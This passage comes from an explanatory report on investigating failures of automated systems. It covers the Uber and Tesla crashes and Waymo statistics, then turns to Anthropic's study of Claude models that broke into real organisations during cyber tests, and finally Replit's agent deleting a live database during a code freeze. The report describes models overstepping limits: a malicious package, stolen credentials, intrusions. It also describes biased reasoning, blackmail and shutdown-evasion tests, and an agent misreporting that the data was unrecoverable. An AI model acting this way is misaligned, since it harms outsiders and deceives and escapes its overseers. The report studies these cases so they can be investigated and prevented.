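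The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding Herzberg would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the software still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

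Volvo's emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed track, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

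### From one log to the whole fleet

To draw a conclusion about other cars, the NTSB had to know whether the software had malfunctioned or worked as designed. The system reported no faults during the trip, and it was designed to discard an object's old positions when it reclassified the object. Uber's other Volvos of the same model ran the same software, so any of them could have lost track of a pedestrian in the same way.

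The log doesn't show how often this would happen. To find out, Uber would have had to search the logs of many other trips for pedestrians whose classification kept changing, then compare the predicted paths with where those people actually went.

Uber's crash statistics gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and that crash, they were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two, a passing pedestrian vandalised it. The Uber car hit something in only two cases, a bent post and a parked car. Nobody could have worked out from these incidents that the software was badly prepared for people crossing between crosswalks. A reviewer could have found this by reading the design with that situation in mind, and Uber was already training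 its operators to expect it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for people crossing anywhere and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than four seconds before it and avoided her. This suggests that the changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which mattered most. Recognising her that early might have been enough without some of the other changes.

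### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the test system's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

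The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software. It also listed three contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Most of the evidence about Uber came from outside the car's log. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed those of the operator in the crash. The NTSB also relied on research about other people, which consistently finds that humans are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, so Uber should have planned for the risk that she would be distracted.

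The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, to require safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars on public roads and to evaluate those assessments. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and that experts review the applications, and it asked the association of state vehicle authorities to encourage other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety risks.

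These recommendations are meant to prevent future crashes. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Arizona prosecuted the operator separately, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In a lawsuit, the two sides may first dispute whether a record exists. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He reached down for his phone, and the car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

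According to Electrek (2025), which relied on the trial transcript, the car combined its video and sensor data into a single file within about three minutes, sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs' lawyers then tried for years to get the data. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence, while Tesla said it had honestly believed the data weren't there.

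The plaintiffs still had access to the car's Autopilot computer. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that a hacker known as greentheonly found the missing data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, according to The Spokesman-Review. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the safety engineer Philip Koopman advises anyone dealing with a serious Tesla crash to make sure nobody touches the car's computer.

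Gadget Review's *Tesla’s $243M Truth Bomb* reports that the sensors had detected the parked vehicle and the pedestrians from a considerable distance, which would undercut any argument that the car could not detect the danger. But the plaintiffs' main arguments were about the design of Autopilot in general. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), they said Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla blamed McGee alone, saying he had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden Autopilot.

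*Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In discussing the punitive damages, Marquette University Law School mentions the suggestions that Tesla had deleted data. If the jurors held this against the company, its handling of the data may have cost it more than the contents of the data did.

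The trial court left the award in place, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation is $43 million, so the limit would be about $129 million.

Crash data can also help a manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver who crashed into a family's home in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had fully pressed the accelerator.

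### Waymo's crash rates

The Tempe and Key Largo crashes can't show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The best evidence on that comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several US cities. Waymo has published results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
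|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo's cars were in about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers of the company's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. They count the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. They take the human rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and weight them toward the places where Waymo drives most.

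Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are unreported and raises the human injury-crash rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The adjustment therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. Waymo doesn't apply it to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

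The human rate also has to count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. A crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a Waymo car that hits a human driver's car adds one to Waymo's total. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are on this measure.

In its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS counted crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, including some without injuries, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%.

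Hawkins reports in The Verge that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The comparison is also limited because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to calculate that driver's crash rate. The method also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. But Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

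### Why deaths are hard to count

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, with one death each, at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a fleet's death rate is below r, an auditor needs enough miles without a death to reduce this chance to 5%:

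e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for US drivers. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph more than 12 years.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the formula applies only if there have been no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million, even if another driver caused the crashes. The rate of 1.09 is also a national average that includes freeways, so it isn't a fair benchmark for taxis on city streets.

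Estimating the death rate itself requires many more miles. The margin of error is roughly 1.96/√d as a share of the estimate, where d is the number of deaths. A margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, the figure GlobalSpec reports from the RAND study. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues that such estimates assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That is a good reason to use other methods for a handful of deaths, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which is calculated directly from the chance of having no deaths.

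Software updates make the problem worse. Waymo combines results from many software versions. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it could hide a dangerous update. If a new version has driven 10 million miles without a death, the same formula rules out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

More common harms require far fewer miles. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough. Companies can also test their software on reconstructions of past crashes. Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

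### Licensing, fault and defects

A regulator deciding whether a fleet should stay on the road needs crash rates, because it has to weigh the crashes the cars cause against those they prevent. These rates don't exist before a fleet launches, so the regulator must base its first decision on test drives, simulations and a review of the design. Waymo says it doesn't use its published rates to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A single crash can still justify stopping a fleet during an investigation. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after Herzberg's death.

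Assigning fault for a collision requires evidence about that collision. Waymo could have the lowest crash rate in the country and still be at fault for a crash in which its car ran a red light. Similarly, the MASAI trial's good results weren't enough to determine the probability of necessity in Karin's case.

Both evidence about a single case and statistics can reveal a defect. In Tempe, investigators found dangerous design choices by studying one crash. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the CJEU accepted statistical evidence. As Mondaq explains, if a group of these devices fails significantly more often than normal, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. Patients shouldn't have to wait for their own devices to fail. But engineers can't tell from the failure rate what to fix,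 so someone still has to examine the devices that failed.

### When a claimant can't prove the defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 rules on defective products. Member states must put it into national law by December 2026, and it covers products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product.

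An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
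- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

Another rule could help when the company hands over everything but the evidence is too complicated to settle the case. Suppose a car's log shows that the software misclassified a pedestrian, but no expert can explain why. If the claimant finds it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the court must presume whichever she can't prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The reason given, quoted in National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person."

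The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A low crash rate across its fleet would probably not be enough, since a rare defect could still have caused this crash. A log showing that the driver had overridden the software would be much stronger evidence, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records.

Under these rules, a manufacturer that withheld crash data stored on its own servers would risk a presumption that its car was defective. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. If the manufacturer never recorded the data, the claimant might have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

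Under the Directive, a manufacturer also can't reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage. In a case like *Benavides*, the victims could therefore claim full compensation from the manufacturer even if the driver was mostly to blame. But in a case like Herzberg's, a court could reduce the compensation because of her own part in the crash. Her family also couldn't prove a defect under the Directive merely by showing that Uber later produced better software.

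## Claude models that broke into real systems during tests

The log of Uber's test car shows how its software classified Elaine Herzberg, but investigators had to study the software's design to learn why it lost track of her path. Explaining what a language-model agent did seems easier, because its record includes the chain of thought, where the model often writes what it is about to do and why. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic used such records to explain why several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers, but six weeks later it withdrew part of that explanation.

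### Seven runs that reached the internet

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in these exercises that they had no internet access. But in some exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, a configuration mistake had left the internet open, and neither company knew until July. In seven runs, models attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise:

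| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had nearly the same name, and took data from it | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
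| An internal research model | Lost its target, searched nearby network addresses and broke into a company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its own target by accident, tried to give up but couldn't, and entered an outsider's machine | It used up its allowance of text |

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, with no person taking part.

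### The explanation Anthropic gave in July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered all but the last of these incidents and relied heavily on the models' chain of thought. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged.

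Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the targets were simulated. It therefore described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend.

Anthropic also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on, while the research model, the newest, stopped. This was consistent with newer models behaving better, though Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

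A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two suspected faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In a much longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said it now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. It also regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

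### Reading the chain of thought

The researchers sorted Mythos 5's reactions, in its reasoning, to new evidence about whether its environment was real. It described 72% of the evidence as part of the simulation and ignored the question for another 27%. It clearly treated something as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1%. In five places it remarked that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. That looks like indifference, although it was not considering a harmful action at any of those points.

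Counting this way is more careful than quoting a few passages, but it still describes only what the model wrote. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's answer, and researchers have found that it often doesn't. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

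Those models are old now, and a model may not need to write much to answer a multiple-choice question. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. A model that plans for hours in writing will probably reveal most of its plan. But it can overlook a warning sign without writing anything about it, which was the problem in the Mythos 5 incident.

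Another way to measure faithfulness is to check whether the written reasons affect the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such incidents, discusses a test in which models blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they blackmailed someone. When Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction from the prompt, telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. An investigator would therefore have had little basis for citing the sentences about self-preservation as evidence of the motive.

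### Showing the evidence to fresh copies

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real by showing separate copies of the model each output from the incident separately, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems, while the model had recognised 1% during the incident. Copies of the research model judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself had said so for 31%.

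This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but the gap exaggerates its bias because the copies hadn't been told there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more convincing that the situation is real than someone without one, especially since these exercises often include realistic details.

Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output it sees is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After n outputs, the odds that the internet is real are 4ⁿ to 99, which is a probability of about 4% after one output, 72% after four and more than 99% after eight. The model could reasonably dismiss the first output but not dozens of them. This calculation treats the outputs as independent. A good simulation would fake many of them together, so the model would need more outputs to reach the same confidence.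 Still, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

### Asking the model

The researchers also stopped the record at various points, inserted a question from a human and collected many answers. Around the time Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when Mythos 5 published the package after about 1,400 actions.

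The answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so this may not show a belief that hardened over time. When the record grew too long, software replaced older parts with a summary. After the second summary, acknowledgements jumped from near zero to about 40%. They also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

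In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. When pressed like this, the model expressed complete certainty that the target was not real 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

The research model's answers about what it would do in a hypothetical situation were no more reliable. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed if it knew the target was real. In 210 of those 225 cases, it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans.

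The wording of a question can also produce the answer. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. The researchers then asked who had granted permission, whether it covered a real company's system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. The model conceded every time that it had no permission. This follow-up practically supplies the answer, so the concession is weak evidence of whether the model thought it had permission during the attack.

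### Rerunning an edited record

An auditor can delete a stranger's debt from a credit file, rerun the credit model once and see the result. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same record can lead to different actions. Investigators therefore use resampling, which means restarting the model many times from a chosen point in the record, with or without edits, and counting how often it acts the same way. The result is a percentage, but every run concerns this one case, just as all 20 pairs of radiologists read Karin's images.

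Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the package, and Opus 4.7 after it had found the real company:

| Model | Change to the record | Runs in which it acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
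| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access isn't permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% |

With the added signs, Mythos 5 said the target might be real far more often (in 88% of runs, up from about 11%), but it then acted much as before. If it had continued only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often, so the July explanation doesn't account for its behaviour. Only the unambiguous statement prevented it from uploading the package as planned, and in 22% of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

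Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. A notice refusing access deterred most attacks, and most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. The two models had done similar things for different reasons, which a developer would need to know to prevent a repeat. More realistic surroundings would not have helped with either model.

Another experiment suggests that Mythos 5 carried on partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that it must not touch any system outside the task. When the reminder came immediately before its next action, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs. When three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from that action, it stopped in only 40%.

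Resampling has weaknesses. Another Claude model often had to invent the replies of outside systems, since nobody could attack the real ones again. The earlier part of the record stays in place, so a model may misbehave partly because that record is already full of misbehaviour. Language models did most of the grading, and people checked only some of it.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is hard to accept after the July report. Resampling doesn't depend on the model describing itself honestly. Anthropic also points out that a badly calibrated grader should affect the edited and unedited runs about equally, and it has the most confidence in comparisons of this kind.

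### The model that stopped

The research model noticed a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack without prompting. In July, its decision to stop looked like the best behaviour in any of the incidents.

When the researchers restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to 10 more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, so the evidence had some influence. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the situation was real, it stopped every time. It always carried on if the sentence said the internet was simulated. Unlike Mythos 5's vague acknowledgements, this model's written conclusion seems to have strongly affected what it did.

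If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of 10 actions, the probability that it would have stopped after n stretches would be 1 − 0.945ⁿ. That reaches 50% after about 130 actions and 90% after about 400. But if a run that continues once tends to continue again, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The original transcript is accurate, and all that mattered to the company under attack was that the model stopped. The transcript is misleading only as evidence of how the model tends to act in such a situation, because it is a single sample that happened to show a rare outcome.

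Researchers also found a simpler way to make the research model stop. Its trouble began when the harness shut down its target machine after 24 hours. When the instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so within four turns in every run that started from that shutdown. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

### Signals inside the network

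As a language model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. Researchers try to read these for information that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at one point into a paragraph of plain English. It also used the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

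The template lens showed signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The sentences themselves contained no such doubt. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real.

These findings are weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The autoencoder can produce false details, so its description of the model may be wrong, as a feature attribution may be. To interpret the 19%, one would also want to know how often the tool outputs "real" when a model is in a simulation.

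Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the autoencoder also consistently described 103 as rationalisations. Anthropic points out that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. With the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which it carried on after saying it would stop. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and chose to stop. Ten cases are too few to support much of a conclusion, and Anthropic treats all these results as only suggestive.

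### Misaligned or mistaken

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful action misaligned if the system knew it was going against the user's intentions, and a mistake if it didn't realise it was causing harm. The essay lists ten worrying results that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism, apparently to protect themselves. They stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing their maths problems.

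In the Claude incidents, further investigation made the initial innocent explanation less convincing. Mythos 5 is still hard to classify, because its answers contradicted one another and so can't all have been honest reports of what it believed, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. They settled on the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which describe how the models handled evidence and risk without judging what they knew.

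The essay recommends testing for a suspected motive by checking whether the model behaves as that motive would lead it to. In its example, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to submit a small code change but was blocked by many old errors in the code. In 13% of runs, it got around the errors by breaking its instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding work. If it was also hiding its conduct, it should have preferred a narrow review that would miss the shortcut. It never did, though it might have recognised that choice as a test.

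The essay defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. By that definition, nobody can establish a motive from one transcript, however closely they read it.

### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found the first three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

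Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such attacks were rare in Anthropic's testing and training, provided that the scan and Claude's review detected them.

The low rate is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 would do in similar circumstances, because most of those transcripts did not combine open internet access with a task that was hard or impossible to finish inside the exercise. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide more relevant evidence. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people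 and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation actively pushes the models towards bad behaviour.

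The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that the environment was fake, which favours the training explanation. But this evidence also relies on what the models wrote.

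The comparison also depends on the situation. When Anthropic placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, but it almost always went ahead when placed at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. An average over many tests could easily hide that difference.

### Why testing before release gave no warning

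Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. It also hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely. Its tests measured how often models misbehaved in the situations its staff had thought of, much as Uber's crash record covered the situations its cars had already been in.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint warning sign, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this kind scored about 2.8 on a 10-point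 scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause.

Better tests of finished models wouldn't solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for incidents that arise earlier in development, and that outside evaluators should have the same access as employees. The Claude incidents happened during pre-release testing. In its assessment of AI companies, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment, though it did consider incidents and companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

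### METR's investigation and the records it needs

Anthropic has investigated its own models, and its first conclusion was the one more favourable to them. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. Its initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. In late November 2026, METR's list of updates, which is incomplete, included no report on the Claude incidents, and no findings appear to be public yet.

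METR has done similar work before. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. But outside access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was free to disclose the redactions.

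According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July that investigations like this should establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident happened and which safeguards were active. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says companies should keep at least the full message history and snapshots of the agent's files so that an incident can be rerun. Even these may not be enough if the agent dealt with live websites, because nobody can reproduce their responses exactly.

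The agent must also be unable to alter the record. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning, but argues that companies should protect their recording systems as carefully as any other critical security equipment. Investigators without a company's records can learn much less. In *Incident Investigations*, Transluce collects cases of agent activity on the public internet, and lists both the model and its operator as unknown in one case.

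Anthropic has published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought. Repeating the resampling would also require access to the same version of the model. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing such access with METR.

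## Checking one agent action before it runs

Anthropic's researchers had weeks to study attacks that were already over, but someone who has to allow or stop an agent's next command may have only seconds, and there is no damage to examine yet.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, and the project's instructions for the agent included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent ran a database command anyway, and Lemkin found his live database empty. The database had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to the agent's own count, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

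The freeze was only an instruction to the model. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit applications also used the same database for testing and live customer data, as Lemkin's company SaaStr explains, so a careless test could destroy real records.

Most of the published details come from the agent's messages to Lemkin, which are much weaker evidence than a log. In 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent writes that it ran the command because the database appeared empty, and that it thought this was safe because a tool had returned "No changes detected". If the database was already empty, that command can't have emptied it. A log of every command, with the number of records before and after each one, would show which command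 deleted the data.

The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation already stated that rollbacks cover database changes, as The Stack points out. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

A reviewer who saw the command before it ran wouldn't have needed the agent's account of it. The freeze was in force and the command could alter live data, which was reason enough to stop it and ask Lemkin.

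Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and promised a postmortem, according to CPO Magazine. The company has since separated the test database from the live one, and Replit's *Production Databases* states that the agent can't modify the live database. But if the agent deletes a column from the test database, the live database loses that column too the next time the user publishes the application. The user therefore has to check such changes before publishing.

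### What a reviewer needs to know about the action

The text of a command often doesn't reveal its effect. For example, "Cancel job 4417" doesn't show whose job it is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied checkers, which are models that approve or block another model's actions. Even with clear rules about which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel, checkers that saw only the commands approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations. When they also saw the results of the agent's earlier commands, which listed each job's owner, they approved 4%.

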